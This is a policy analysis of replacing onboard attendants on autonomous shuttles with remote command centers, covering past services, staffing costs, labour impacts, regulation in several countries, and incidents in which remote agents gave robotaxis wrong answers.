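The ParkShuttle, on the edge of Rotterdam in the Netherlands, is the oldest example. It first opened in 1999 and connected a metro station with a business park. Staff in a control room supervised its small driverless buses. The buses had their own lane and met other traffic only at crossings, so the ADS rarely had to deal with a parked van or an impatient driver.

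In 2021, EasyMile began running a shuttle without an attendant on a hospital and research campus in Toulouse, France. The route was about 600 meters (0.4 miles) long, and the shuttle shared it with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A responder could walk from one end to the other in about seven minutes, less than the 10 minutes assumed earlier for a two-mile route.

Japan's first service of this kind opened in May 2023 in the small town of Eiheiji. Seven-seat carts resembling golf carts ran along a former railway bed, which they shared with pedestrians and cyclists but not ordinary car traffic. The course was 2 kilometers (1.2 miles) long, and the carts drove at no more than 12 km/h (7.5 mph), according to The Star's *Japan’s first fully autonomous vehicle suspended* (2023). One person supervised up to three carts remotely.

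On October 29, 2023, a cart moving at low speed hit a bicycle parked at the side of the path, and the town suspended the service. The accident was minor, but an attendant would probably have seen the bicycle in time. The operator went back a stage after this one collision, which is roughly what a cautious plan should require. Unattended service resumed in March 2024, more than four months after the accident.

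More recently, the Chinese company WeRide ran a minibus on a fixed loop at Resorts World Sentosa, an island resort in Singapore, with a safety officer aboard for about a year. It removed the officer in July 2025. Like a campus, a resort offers the advantages of slow traffic, a short loop and nearby staff.

| Service | Route | Traffic | Staff aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParkShuttle, Rotterdam | Metro station to business park | Own lane, with crossings | None |
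| EasyMile, Toulouse | 0.4 miles on a medical campus | Shared | None from 2021 |
| Eiheiji, Japan | 1.2 miles on a former railway | Walkers and cyclists | None from 2023, with a suspension |
| WeRide, Singapore | Short loop in a resort | Shared, slow | None from July 2025 |
| NAVI, Jacksonville | 3.5-mile downtown loop | Mostly ordinary city traffic | Attendant at the wheel |

As Wilson points out, JTA's Skyway trains ran without drivers, unlike the vans meant to succeed them. The Skyway had run since 1989, so the agency had decades of experience with unattended vehicles. But because the trains had an elevated track to themselves, very little of that experience would have helped with construction cones on Bay Street.

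### Does this support removal in mixed traffic?

Each unattended shuttle had a separate lane, a low speed or a very short route, and some had more than one. None ran in city traffic on a loop of several miles at NAVI's speed. These shuttles show that remote supervision can work for passenger service in favorable conditions.

A separate lane prevents many requests for help, but not all. The Loop's shuttles needed a takeover once every 8.4 miles. If a separate lane had prevented every takeover caused by other road users, attendants would still have taken over about once every 20 miles because of objects in the path, lost signals and faults. The services that succeeded on separate routes must therefore have had better reliability as well as less traffic.

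Low speed makes mistakes less harmful. At 35 mph, the top speed that Jacksonville Today gives for NAVI's vans, a vehicle has about 22 times as much kinetic energy as it would at the Eiheiji carts' limit of 7.5 mph. But low speed doesn't make the ADS better at recognizing things, as the parked bicycle showed. In mixed traffic, drivers stuck behind a very slow shuttle may also overtake it in dangerous places.

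A short route mostly helps the staff who support the shuttle. They can learn every crossing, test the data link along the whole route and reach a stranded passenger on foot. These advantages don't depend on the ADS, so a town could get some of them on a longer route by paying to station more responders along it.

Operators removed attendants first where they expected it to be easy, so we can't tell from these successes how the same vehicles would have done downtown. Toulouse comes closest to a test of mixed traffic, but its slow campus road has fewer trucks, turning lanes and hurried drivers than a city center.

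Waymo's robotaxis provide better evidence on mixed traffic. They carry passengers through several large cities without onboard staff, at ordinary speeds and without dedicated lanes. This shows that a capable ADS can handle a difficult route without an attendant, but a particular shuttle's ADS may be less capable, and a shared cabin may still need staff.

Even within one company, location affects when the onboard operator can be removed. In 2025, May Mobility began carrying passengers without an operator aboard in Peachtree Corners, Georgia, an Atlanta suburb with a technology park and mild winters. Its goMARTI vans in northern Minnesota still needed an operator at the end of 2024, especially in extreme cold. A town with hard winters would learn more from the Minnesota service.

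A successful shuttle elsewhere is therefore a good reason to start a trial in mixed traffic, but it doesn't justify skipping any of the trial's stages. An operator with a route like NAVI's could begin removing attendants on the easiest part. JTA, for example, could have tried a short unattended shuttle in the dedicated lane near the stadium while keeping attendants aboard on Bay Street. Passengers going farther would have had to change vehicles, but the center's staff would have had a few months of practice supervising shuttles without attendants.

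## Does removing attendants reduce staff and cost?

A service with 14 shuttles could cut its staff from about 25 people to about 11 by replacing attendants with a command center. A service with three shuttles would also need about 11 people to replace about five attendants, so it could save money only by sharing remote staff with other services.

### Two payrolls

Both totals assume 1.8 people per post for a service open 60 hours a week. The remote crew has six posts: two agents, a supervisor, a passenger support worker and two field responders. It has one more responder than the minimum crew because ramp visits and breakdowns can happen at the same time.

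Costs fall less than headcount because the remaining jobs probably pay more. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2025), a working document from the French transport ministry, gives costs that the ministry and industry expect by about 2030. A driver costs €40,000 a year, including employer charges. Remote agents cost 1.25 times as much per hour as drivers, and field workers 1.5 times as much, including their travel and equipment. Each remote desk adds €15,000 a year for equipment and rent. Launching a service costs €300,000 more for certification, safety testing, mapping and setting up remote support.

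The table applies these prices to the example fleet, assuming that attendants and passenger support workers earn the same as drivers, that supervisors cost 1.5 times as much, and that extra data links cost €2,000 per shuttle per year. It spreads the launch cost over ten years. The crew for 28 shuttles has one more agent and one more responder.

| Annual cost | 3 shuttles | 14 shuttles | 28 shuttles |
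|---|---|---|---|
| Attendants | 5 people; €216,000 | 25 people; €1,008,000 | 50 people; €2,016,000 |
| Remote and field staff | 11 people; €576,000 | 11 people; €576,000 | 14 people; €774,000 |
| Desks and rent | €60,000 | €60,000 | €75,000 |
| Launch cost | €30,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Data links | €6,000 | €28,000 | €56,000 |
| Total without attendants | €672,000 | €694,000 | €935,000 |
| Saving | None; costs €456,000 more | €314,000 | €1,081,000 |

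Remote supervision and onboard attendants need the same number of people at six shuttles, but they cost the same only at about ten. The remote crew, desks and launch cost come to €666,000 a year however few shuttles there are. Each shuttle saves €70,000 a year in attendant pay after subtracting the cost of its data links. Dividing the fixed cost by the saving per shuttle gives a break-even point of 9.5 shuttles.

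The saving at 14 shuttles is easily lost. If the operator promises to watch every shuttle continuously, it needs two or three more posts at about €105,000 each, and three would cancel the saving. An unreliable ADS also reduces the saving, because more requests require more agents and responders. DGITM concludes that this could badly damage the financial case while the technology is immature. Its model also requires at least two agents on duty, so one can supervise the rest of the fleet while the other deals with a problem.

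Remote driving would probably cost more than attendants. Madadi and colleagues estimated that it would save at least 40% of truck drivers' labor costs. But at their ratio of 0.6 operators per truck, 14 shuttles would need nine remote drivers. The payroll for these drivers, the supervisor, the support worker and the responders would be about 20% higher than the attendants'. On railways, Europe's Rail's *D38.9 Analyses of data collected benefits and KPIs* (2026) similarly found that remote driving could save the time staff spend traveling to trains, but that extra staff or equipment sometimes offset the gain.

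The operator also has to pay both crews while it tests the command center with attendants still aboard. For 14 shuttles, each year of overlap would cost about €694,000, which would take more than two years of savings to recover.

### What a small service can share

If five towns with three shuttles apiece share one center, each town pays a fifth of the cost of the desks and their staff, or €84,000 a year. Each town also pays for its own launch, data links and one responder, which brings its total to €228,000, compared with €216,000 for attendants.

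Sharing the center therefore removes most of the extra cost but doesn't quite save the town money. To do that, the town would also have to share its responder. If the local bus depot could use that person for half of each shift and pay half the cost, the town's total would fall to €174,000. But the responder would have to be free to leave the depot at once, which may not be possible for a bus mechanic in the middle of a brake repair.

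### Compared with an ordinary van

A town can also buy an ordinary van and hire a driver. DGITM prices the automated equipment for a shuttle at €150,000, plus €12,000 a year for software and €15,000 a year for maintenance. Each shuttle also needs an extra hour of preparation at the depot every day. If the equipment lasts ten years, automation adds about €48,000 per shuttle per year.

On these figures, 28 shuttles without attendants would cost about €263,000 a year more than 28 ordinary vans with drivers. Removing the attendants would save over €1 million a year, but only because the town had chosen an expensive vehicle.

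Automation compares better on cost when shuttles run longer hours, because the equipment costs about the same however long they run each day. DGITM assumes that each post takes three people, which corresponds to about 14 hours of service a day, seven days a week. With that staffing, the break-even point against ordinary vans would be about 16 shuttles. But passengers are more likely to be alone with a stranger on evenings and weekends, so the most profitable hours may be the hardest to run without an attendant.

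The Federal Transit Administration, the US agency that funds public transit, reached a much more favorable result in 2018. It modeled a two-mile route with two vehicles running 14 hours a day for ten years. Two vans with drivers would cost $2.8 million, two automated shuttles with attendants $3.1 million, and the same shuttles without attendants $583,000.

The analysts did not include remote staff, field testing, safety evaluations or staff training. By their figures, the two attendants cost about $298,000 a year. Two remote agents working the same hours for the same pay would cost the same, so the operator would save nothing even before hiring a supervisor or a responder.

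The analysts warned that slow shuttles may require larger fleets. Matching one van would take two or three shuttles under most of the conditions they tested, and four to six in the worst cases. They calculated that five unattended shuttles could still be cheaper than one van with a driver, but this calculation again left out remote staff.

### What transit and shuttles actually cost

Wages and benefits made up about 64% of US bus operating expenses, according to figures in the American Public Transportation Association's *2025 Public Transportation Fact Book*. This is more than an agency could save by removing drivers, because it also covers mechanics, managers and other staff. Operating a bus cost about $182 per hour of passenger service.

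Small vehicles can be much cheaper. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) estimates that six-passenger minivan shuttles in Atlanta would cost $35 to $50 an hour to operate.

Jacksonville's NAVI cost far more. JTA's $36 million contract with Beep works out to $7.2 million a year over five years. Running a van every seven minutes on a loop of up to 20 minutes takes only about three vans, so the cost over the 12-hour weekday service was roughly $800 per van-hour. If all 14 vans had run throughout, it would have been about $170. These estimates are rough because the contract also covers maintenance and JTA may not have spent the full amount.

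The vans were expensive too, at about $390,000 each, according to News4JAX (2025). The Federal Transit Administration had assumed $45,000 for an ordinary van and $200,000 for an automated shuttle. News4JAX (2026) reported that the city's auditor attributed $7 million of JTA's later cost overruns to operating NAVI.

NAVI paid for attendants and a command center at the same time, so its costs can't show what an unattended service would cost. But attendants probably weren't the main expense. Staffing three attendant posts for 60 hours a week would take five or six people, who would account for less than a tenth of the annual contract even at $100,000 each.

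### What happened on driverless metros

Metros have removed onboard staff on a much larger scale. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* drew on questionnaires and interviews with metro operators and on data from 23 lines. It concluded that running trains unattended could reduce staff by 30% to 70%. The example fleet's cut from 25 people to 11, or 56%, is within that range.

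Wage savings depended on whether unattended lines paid their staff more. Unattended lines also cost more to build. Two metros had estimated a return on investment of 10% to 15% a year, but the paper found little evidence overall on the financial results.

A metro has two large advantages over a shuttle service. Each train carries hundreds of people, so control-room staff supervise far fewer vehicles for the same number of passengers. The track is also closed to traffic, which prevents most of the problems that shuttles need help with. But keeping people off the track can be expensive. Washington, D.C., plans to spend nearly $1 billion upgrading its Red Line, including adding platform barriers, so that trains could run without an operator as early as 2033 (McMurray, 2026, *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*).

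Some metro lines meet the standard for unattended operation but still have an attendant on every train, for example to help customers, according to *Research* by Community of Metros, a group that compares metro operators. On London's Docklands Light Railway, by contrast, the attendant has to close the doors.

A shuttle operator could keep a few roving attendants instead of one in every vehicle. With the request and ramp rates used earlier, the two field responders for 14 shuttles would spend only about 15% of their time on visits. They could spend much of the rest riding the shuttles, particularly in the evening. This would add no posts, but a responder on a moving shuttle might take longer to reach a stranded vehicle than one waiting at the depot with a van.

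### Where the work goes

The National Academies study considers five uses of automation in transit. Automation extends to passenger service in four of them, while in the fifth, buses drive themselves only around the depot yard. For each use, the study compares having an attendant aboard with having a remote operator.

| Job | If the attendant stays | If the attendant goes |
|---|---|---|
| Bus operator | Drives less, spends more time on customers and inspections | Moves to a remote desk, helps vehicles and passengers, and handles emergencies |
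| Dispatcher | Still deals mainly with the attendants | Monitors vehicles and directs the remote operators |
| Street supervisor | Investigates incidents and organizes detours | Also helps passengers and may be first to reach an incident |
| Service worker | Cleans and checks sensors | Also inspects vehicles before and after trips |
| Mechanic | Repairs sensors and electronics | Does the same work |

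Scheduling would change little if attendants stayed aboard, since each vehicle would still need one person, with the same breaks and shift changes. Moving operators to remote desks changes how many people an agency needs and where they work.

Automating the yard would be less disruptive, but it may not save money. According to the study, operators would spend the time saved on other work. Federal Transit Administration analysts thought automation could cut yard staff from two to one at a Michigan garage with 46 buses, but the saving would not quite cover the cost of the equipment.

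The study's estimates of job losses are intentionally extreme. National Academies' *Calculator Assumption Descriptions and Rationale* explains that they assume agencies automate immediately and workers have no job protections. Retirements and vacancies may absorb many of the losses. If a fifth of the remaining attendants left each year and the operator didn't replace them, it would take almost four years to go from 25 attendants to 11 people. An operator that wanted the full saving sooner would have to lay people off or find them other work.

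### The new jobs

Beep's *Command Center Supervisor-Autonomous Mobility (Orlando, FL)* advertises a job that pays about $75,000 a year, plus a possible bonus. The supervisor manages the remote agents, helps them diagnose faults and takes charge during incidents. Applicants need a college degree, one to two years in technical support, at least two years of leadership experience, a clean driving record and Beep's certification for operating its vehicles. They must also be willing to work weekends and occasional overnight shifts.

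An experienced attendant may already have the driving record and the certification, but probably doesn't meet the other requirements. Support and responder jobs are a better match, since attendants already do much of that work. With technical training, many could probably become remote agents too. In Germany, however, the law requires remote agents to have an engineering or technical qualification, which would exclude some attendants.

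The remote crew also has too few jobs for all 25 attendants. It has about nine people for 14 shuttles, not counting supervisors, so at least 16 attendants would have to leave shuttle work even if the operator hired nobody from outside.

A city loses even more jobs when its shuttles are supervised from elsewhere. Beep's supervisor works in Orlando and oversees shuttles wherever the company runs them. If a center in Orlando, about 140 miles away, replaced Jacksonville's attendants, only the field responder jobs would remain in the city, or about four jobs for the 14-shuttle fleet. Some robotaxi companies have put remote agents in other countries.

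An agency can keep more of the work local by employing the staff itself. JTA's *U2C Operation & Maintenance Basic Requirements* (2019), a draft by consultants, compared three arrangements: a contractor could do everything for at least the first two years, JTA could staff the control center and the vehicles while a contractor maintained them, or JTA could do nearly everything from the start.

The consultants saw a clear advantage in using JTA's own staff, who already ran the driverless Skyway. A contractor's new employees would take longer to learn the work. The contractor would probably charge more, but it would take on more of the risk while early faults were being fixed. An agency that chooses a contractor, as JTA eventually did, could require it to interview the current attendants first for any new post and to train them before their old posts end.

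Remote jobs may still be better than the ones they replace, because agents work indoors and don't have to deal with aggressive passengers in person. But they may also handle one problem after another for hours, or spend a quiet night watching screens. According to Streetsblog (2022), Carnegie Mellon researchers have suggested that automation could make transit operators more important and bring their pay and status closer to those of airline pilots, but only if federal regulators act first. The pilot comparison fits an operator who stays aboard a complex vehicle better than it fits a remote agent approving paths for 14 vehicles.

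### The unions' case and the operators' reply

John Samuelsen, international president of the Transport Workers Union (TWU), told McMurray that automated trains are "a catastrophe waiting to happen," because passengers would have to evacuate by themselves next to an electrified rail. Most shuttle passengers could step onto the sidewalk, but a wheelchair user whose chair is strapped to the floor couldn't, so Samuelsen's argument also applies to shuttles for that passenger.

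The union's statistics are less convincing. TWU (2021) notes that collisions involving autonomous vehicles in California rose from 29 in 2017 to 67 in 2018. The number of permitted vehicles doubled over the same period, so the rate rose only from 8.9 to 10.2 collisions per 100 vehicles. Those numbers don't account for how far the vehicles drove, and they are eight years old.

TWU also warns that cities may buy automation because it is a "shiny new object" rather than to solve a transportation problem. Jacksonville's NAVI supports this argument, since it cost millions of dollars a year and carried few passengers.

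Research from Carnegie Mellon urged agencies to use human operators on automated vehicles, and TWU praised it, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic21, a transportation institute at the university, recommended that transit agencies analyze the hazards of automation together with frontline employees and their unions. That would be worthwhile even for a shuttle operator determined to remove its attendants, because attendants know about problems they solve but never record.

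Transit managers reply that people make mistakes too. Vance Tsuda, who directs Honolulu's driverless Skyline, told McMurray that automation hadn't caused a single crash or injury there, and that a person is more likely than a machine to overlook an open door. This is a good argument for automating door checks, but it doesn't apply when a passenger collapses. Skyline also runs on an elevated track and had been open only about three years.

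Managers also say automation leaves plenty of work for people. Randy Clarke, who runs Washington's Metro, said an automated Metro would still need workers to maintain the tracks and respond to emergencies. JTA cites a university study that projects more than 800 jobs from its automated transit program and a shuttle factory combined. The factory jobs wouldn't necessarily go to attendants.

An operator can't save the full cost of its attendants and also keep them all employed. It could use the savings to run more service, which would create some jobs and benefit passengers. Unions would have more reason to believe a promise to do this if the contract included the number of extra service hours and a date.

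TWU (2021) calls for agencies to notify workers 24 months before buying automated technology, prepare a plan to retrain or move them, and bargain over the changes. Two years is a long time in this field, but testing a command center with attendants aboard could easily take a year. An operator could train attendants as agents and responders during that time, which would also give the new center some staff who know the route.

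In US law, a provision known as Section 13(c) requires an agency that receives federal transit grants to make fair arrangements for employees whom the funded project might harm. These arrangements must preserve existing contracts and bargaining rights, keep individual workers from ending up worse off, and provide for retraining and for rehiring people who lose their jobs. The Department of Labor must certify the arrangements before the agency can receive the money.

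National Academies researchers thought that Section 13(c), union contracts and agencies' own reluctance to lay off staff could slow or even prevent job losses. Job protection is probably strongest when an agency automates an existing bus route, because the drivers already have jobs and union contracts. Attendants on a new shuttle service may have much less protection, particularly if they work for a contractor that hired them for a temporary pilot.

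## Who oversees the command center, and who answers for its mistakes?

No US federal rule sets how many agents a command center needs or how quickly they must answer. California gives police and firefighters, but not passengers, the right to reach a remote human agent within 30 seconds. Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan also make somebody responsible for a driverless vehicle, but neither they nor California set a supervision ratio in their main legislation. A transit agency that wants a tested staffing level has to require one in its contract.

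### The rules in four places

The California column is based on GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), which reproduces the current law and the changes that take effect on July 1, 2028. Germany's rules are in its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, and a 2022 ordinance. Britain's are in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and a 2018 insurance law. Japan's are in its accident compensation law and its Road Traffic Act, as amended from April 2023.

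| | California | Germany | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote person | Required if no operator is aboard | Required: a "technical supervisor" | A licensed operator oversees journeys with nobody in charge aboard | Required: a supervisor at a remote desk or aboard |
| Response time | 30 seconds for emergency officials; from 2028, "immediately" for all requests | Prompt, with no number of seconds | Left to regulations | No number of seconds |
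| Fixed ratio | No | No | Not in the Act | No |
| Training | State motor vehicle rules require it | Technical qualification and training on the vehicle | Left to regulations | Operator must provide it |
| Records | From 2028, responses to incidents, sent to the state every quarter | Each intervention, with position, speed and network delay | Left to regulations | Data on when the ADS was operating |
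| Liability | Manufacturer pays civil penalties; ordinary law decides injury claims | Vehicle's keeper pays, even without fault, up to a cap | Insurer pays first and can recover from whoever was at fault | Whoever runs the vehicle pays for injuries, with narrow exceptions |

German law requires the vehicle to reject any maneuver proposed by the technical supervisor that would endanger people, which is also the developers' main safety promise. The vehicle must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition, and the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately. The law allows one person to cover several shuttles because the supervisor does not have to watch each vehicle continuously.

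The British Act separates the company that answers for how a vehicle drives from the licensed operator that oversees its journeys. This suits shuttles, because one company often supplies the ADS and another runs the service. Either one commits an offense if it withholds safety information from the regulator or gives false information. But the Act leaves most of the operator's daily duties to regulations, and the government planned to bring the full system into force only in the second half of 2027.

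In Japan, an operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene. Eiheiji's limit of three carts per supervisor applied only to that service.

### California's 30 seconds

CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024) explains that California's limit comes from a 2024 law. The limit covers a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and a voice device on each vehicle. Whoever answers must be able to immobilize the vehicle, let an official move it or move it as the official directs. The limit doesn't apply to passengers' calls, so a company could comply even if an injured passenger waited 10 minutes for an answer.

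The person answering the phone line must also have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads," a phrase the law doesn't define. Nobody could literally be aware of every vehicle in a fleet of thousands, since people in the Coventry experiment monitored best with five to seven vehicles. A city could test for this awareness by calling the line and asking where a particular shuttle is, whether it is moving and how many people are aboard.

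From July 2028, companies must also have enough staff to respond "immediately" to every call or incident in which a vehicle needs remote support. Read literally, this rule forbids any queue. In the example fleet of 14 shuttles, two agents would leave about 5% of requests waiting, and three would leave 0.6%. If a software fault stopped every shuttle at once, the company would need 14 agents. The law exempts failures of the wider phone network, but not failures of the company's own software.

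The state's motor vehicle department can't renew or expand a company's permit unless the company itself certifies that it meets these requirements. Under the new fines, a company can owe up to $5,000 for failing to send a technician when required and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes, but the fines don't apply to slow answers.

The 30 minutes begin when an official requests a technician. If firefighters first spend 10 minutes trying to solve the problem by phone, a shuttle could block them for 40 minutes before the company risks the larger fine. The bill's author had in mind a case from August 2025, when an autonomous vehicle was stranded for about 30 minutes near a grass fire outside Redwood City until a highway patrol officer managed to move it, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous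 Vehicles*, from the senator's office.

Two other provisions especially affect shuttles. If a vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral, move it as an official directs or switch it off. California can't permit a commercial vehicle that doesn't comply. The law also restricts who can act as a technician. An outside contractor must either employ at least 50 technicians or use a towing company that already works with the police or a transportation agency, so a town may not be able to borrow a responder from its bus depot.

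Lawmakers dropped a fixed staffing ratio from the bill, though GovBuddy's summary still describes an earlier version that required one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. The example fleet would have needed five workers under that version instead of two. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticized the bill's "arbitrary and prescriptive mandates" and argued for performance standards. The objection is fair when applied to a ratio, because two fleets of the same size can produce very different amounts of work. But a performance standard protects passengers only if somebody outside the company measures performance.

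### The federal position

NHTSA regulates vehicles, so it can influence a command center mainly by attaching conditions when it exempts a vehicle from federal standards. A shuttle built without a steering wheel or mirrors usually needs an exemption because it can't meet those standards. Zoox told Markey that its demonstration exemption expressly permits remote guidance and includes training and reporting requirements.

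These conditions can also cover attendants. When NHTSA let EasyMile's shuttles carry passengers again in 2020, it required better attendant training and an alternative handheld control. An operator under similar terms has to ask NHTSA to change them before removing the attendant. NAVI's Ford vans could meet the standards without an exemption, so an operator using similar vans would probably avoid this step.

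NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes that happen while an ADS is driving or within 30 seconds of its use. The order doesn't cover dangerous mistakes that cause no crash, such as an agent sending a shuttle through a red light when every other driver brakes in time.

Federal rules separately require transit agencies that receive certain grants to keep a safety plan that identifies hazards, tracks whether precautions work and names an accountable executive. In large urban areas, a committee with equal numbers of managers and frontline workers must approve the plan. Removing attendants is the kind of change an agency should analyze in its plan, but the federal rules don't specify how many remote agents are enough.

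Several bills would fill some of the gaps. The AV Safety Data Act, introduced in the Senate in January 2026, would require companies to report miles driven, unplanned stops and injuries (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). In March, Markey promised another bill covering agents' location and qualifications, network delay and reporting, his office said. As of May 2026, a House transportation bill would require remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers for autonomous commercial vehicles to work in the United States (quoted in Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash*, 2026). That bill mainly targets trucks that cross state lines, so it may not apply to a city shuttle.

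### What seven developers told Senator Markey

Markey asked 14 questions in his letters of February 3, 2026. Eleven were about how remote assistance works, including how often agents help, where they work, how long messages take and how the company keeps records. The other three were about training and fatigue, internal policies such as ratios, and incidents in which remote assistance played a part.

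| Company | Where agents work | Average one-way delay | One disclosed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | Records every session under the agent's user ID |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms | Records agents' screens throughout the shift |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | Trains agents for about 60 days |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Adds California agents to its state permits |
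| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Audits selected sessions every week |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) | Retests agents every six months |
| Zoox | United States | Worst case only: 333 ms | Records all agents' inputs |

The companies' answers are most detailed about hiring and discipline, and describe driving record checks, drug policies and breaks at length. No company said how often its agents help. The published replies also contain no error rate or ratio of agents to vehicles, although Waymo gave its fleet size and the number of agents on duty.

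Some companies gave reasons for not disclosing the numbers. May Mobility argued that the numbers aren't standardized, so comparing companies could mislead people. Waymo called the number of requests "not material" because its automated driving system resolves most of them before an agent answers, and said disclosure would help competitors. Rudin and colleagues also advise against using request counts as a safety measure, because a more cautious fleet may ask for help more often.

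That is a good reason not to rank companies by their request counts, but it doesn't justify withholding the counts from a regulator or a customer. Without them, nobody outside a company can calculate whether it has enough agents. The companies could have given Markey the counts and explained what triggers a request.

The companies also gave little detail about incidents. Motional was the only one to state plainly that remote assistance had played no part in any crash or near miss. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) answered the question by repeating that Aurora's system stays in control. Waymo withheld its answer as confidential. Its February 17 reply did not mention that five weeks earlier an agent's wrong answer had sent one of its cars past a stopped school bus.

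### The dispute over agents abroad

Waymo was the only one of the seven with agents outside the United States. About half work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driver's license, not an American one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey called this "risky" because messages take longer to arrive, foreign agents may not know American road rules, and another country's laws may govern data security. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, has also raised concerns, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

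Waymo argues in its reply that network quality matters more than distance. Its two American centers are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. The company trains Philippine agents in local road rules, tests their English and checks their driving records. Its senior event response team works entirely in the United States.

Waymo's argument about delay is more convincing than Markey's. An extra 100 ms each way adds a fifth of a second to a request that takes several seconds to answer, and Waymo's agents don't steer. Markey's point would be much stronger for remote driving, where a shuttle at 12 mph travels almost two feet during each extra 100 ms of delay.

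The license question is harder to settle. A US license shows that someone passed a test on road rules, but not that they can judge a street in Austin from a video feed. Waymo could answer much of the criticism by publishing error rates for each center. If agents in Manila and Michigan made equally few serious mistakes on the same kinds of request, their licenses would matter less.

The command center's location may matter more after a mistake. American investigators can more easily interview an agent or inspect a workplace in Michigan than abroad. Agents at a nearby center are also more likely to know the area and can coordinate more easily with the fire department, so a distant American center would have some of the same drawbacks as one abroad.

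California lawmakers' compromise on where remote staff must be located isn't entirely consistent. The law's introduction says that anyone giving vehicles "remote input" must be in the United States, but the binding requirement covers only remote drivers, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines can keep advising cars in California. The version amended on May 18 applied the requirement to remote assistants too, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026).

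### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed.

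Three cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The robotaxi sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and the agent, who worked in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The robotaxi drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

The ADS had cautiously stopped and requested help, but the human agent's answer made the situation more dangerous. Markey asks in his report whether the agent had a US license or was looking at outdated video. However, the agent was in Michigan, so this case doesn't support the argument against overseas staff.

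Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* shows that the agency opened an investigation after an incident in Atlanta in September 2025. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The Austin incident happened a month later, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another in Austin on March 25.

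The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The table shows what each party contributes to such a decision and what an investigator would want to know. The last row applies to a shuttle that operates without a transit agency, as Austin's robotaxi did.

| Party | Its part in the decision | What an investigator would want |
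|---|---|---|
| Agent | Answered "No" | What the agent saw, and for how long |
| Interface | Framed the question and chose the view | The screen exactly as it appeared |
| Operator | Trained, scheduled and assessed the agent | Error rates, workload and pressure to answer quickly |
| ADS developer | Decided how much weight the answer carried | What the vehicle's own sensors had detected |
| Transit agency | Chose the route, the contractor and the tests | Whether it checked school bus stops before opening |

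The agent may have been careless, but the question's wording could have contributed to the mistake. It combined two questions, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An agent who recognized the bus but couldn't see the lights might answer "No" to the second part. The passing cars may also have suggested that the bus wasn't loading. A better screen would ask about the bus and its signals separately, show a close-up of the stop arm and offer "can't tell" as an answer.

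A wrong "Yes" only delays an empty car until the bus leaves, but a wrong "No" could kill a child. The developer could have made the car wait until two agents agreed it was safe to go. If each agent were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 requests. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because both would be looking at the same video and could misread it in the same way.

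As the operator, Waymo decides how to judge its agents' performance. It told Markey that it measures correctness and handling time, and that it immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes until they complete remedial training. Retraining is sensible, but an agent who expects to lose their certification may not report an error that nobody else noticed. Rudin and colleagues recommend a "just culture," in which staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment. Aurora says it investigates how an error happened and may change its tools as a result.

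In Austin, one company was both operator and developer, but Jacksonville's NAVI involved a transit agency, an operator, an ADS supplier and a main contractor. After a similar mistake there, the operator could have blamed the software for accepting a bad answer, and the supplier could have blamed the agent for giving it. An injured child's family might have had to sue all four organizations to find out which was responsible. Under the German system, the vehicle's keeper would pay the family first, and the companies could argue later about their shares.

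### Is a remote agent a driver?

Koopman argues that anyone whose input directly causes a crash is a driver in practice, whatever the company calls them. In his example, a remote assistant told a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco that a red light was green. The car entered the intersection, which led to a mishap with a vehicle that had the right of way. Nobody was seriously injured. Koopman points out that we would normally call a person who decides to run a red light the driver and blame them for the result. He would call anyone who currently provides remote assistance that involves moving the vehicle a driver.

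Developers say a remote agent only offers information and the automated driving system decides what to do with it. Aurora led an industry group's work on a 2023 guide that defines remote assistance this way, and under which an agent can't perform safety-critical functions. When TÜV SÜD audited Waymo in 2025, it checked the company's practices against this guide, so the audit relied on the industry's own definition. TÜV SÜD also spent several days at one center watching training and daily work, but Waymo doesn't mention any measurement of wrong answers in its description of the audit.

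The industry is right that advising and steering are different jobs, which need different training, equipment and limits on delay. California also makes this distinction, and the agent in Michigan would be an assistant under its definitions.

But the distinction doesn't rule out assistance causing a crash. In the red light and school bus cases, the ADS stayed in control and still acted on a wrong answer.

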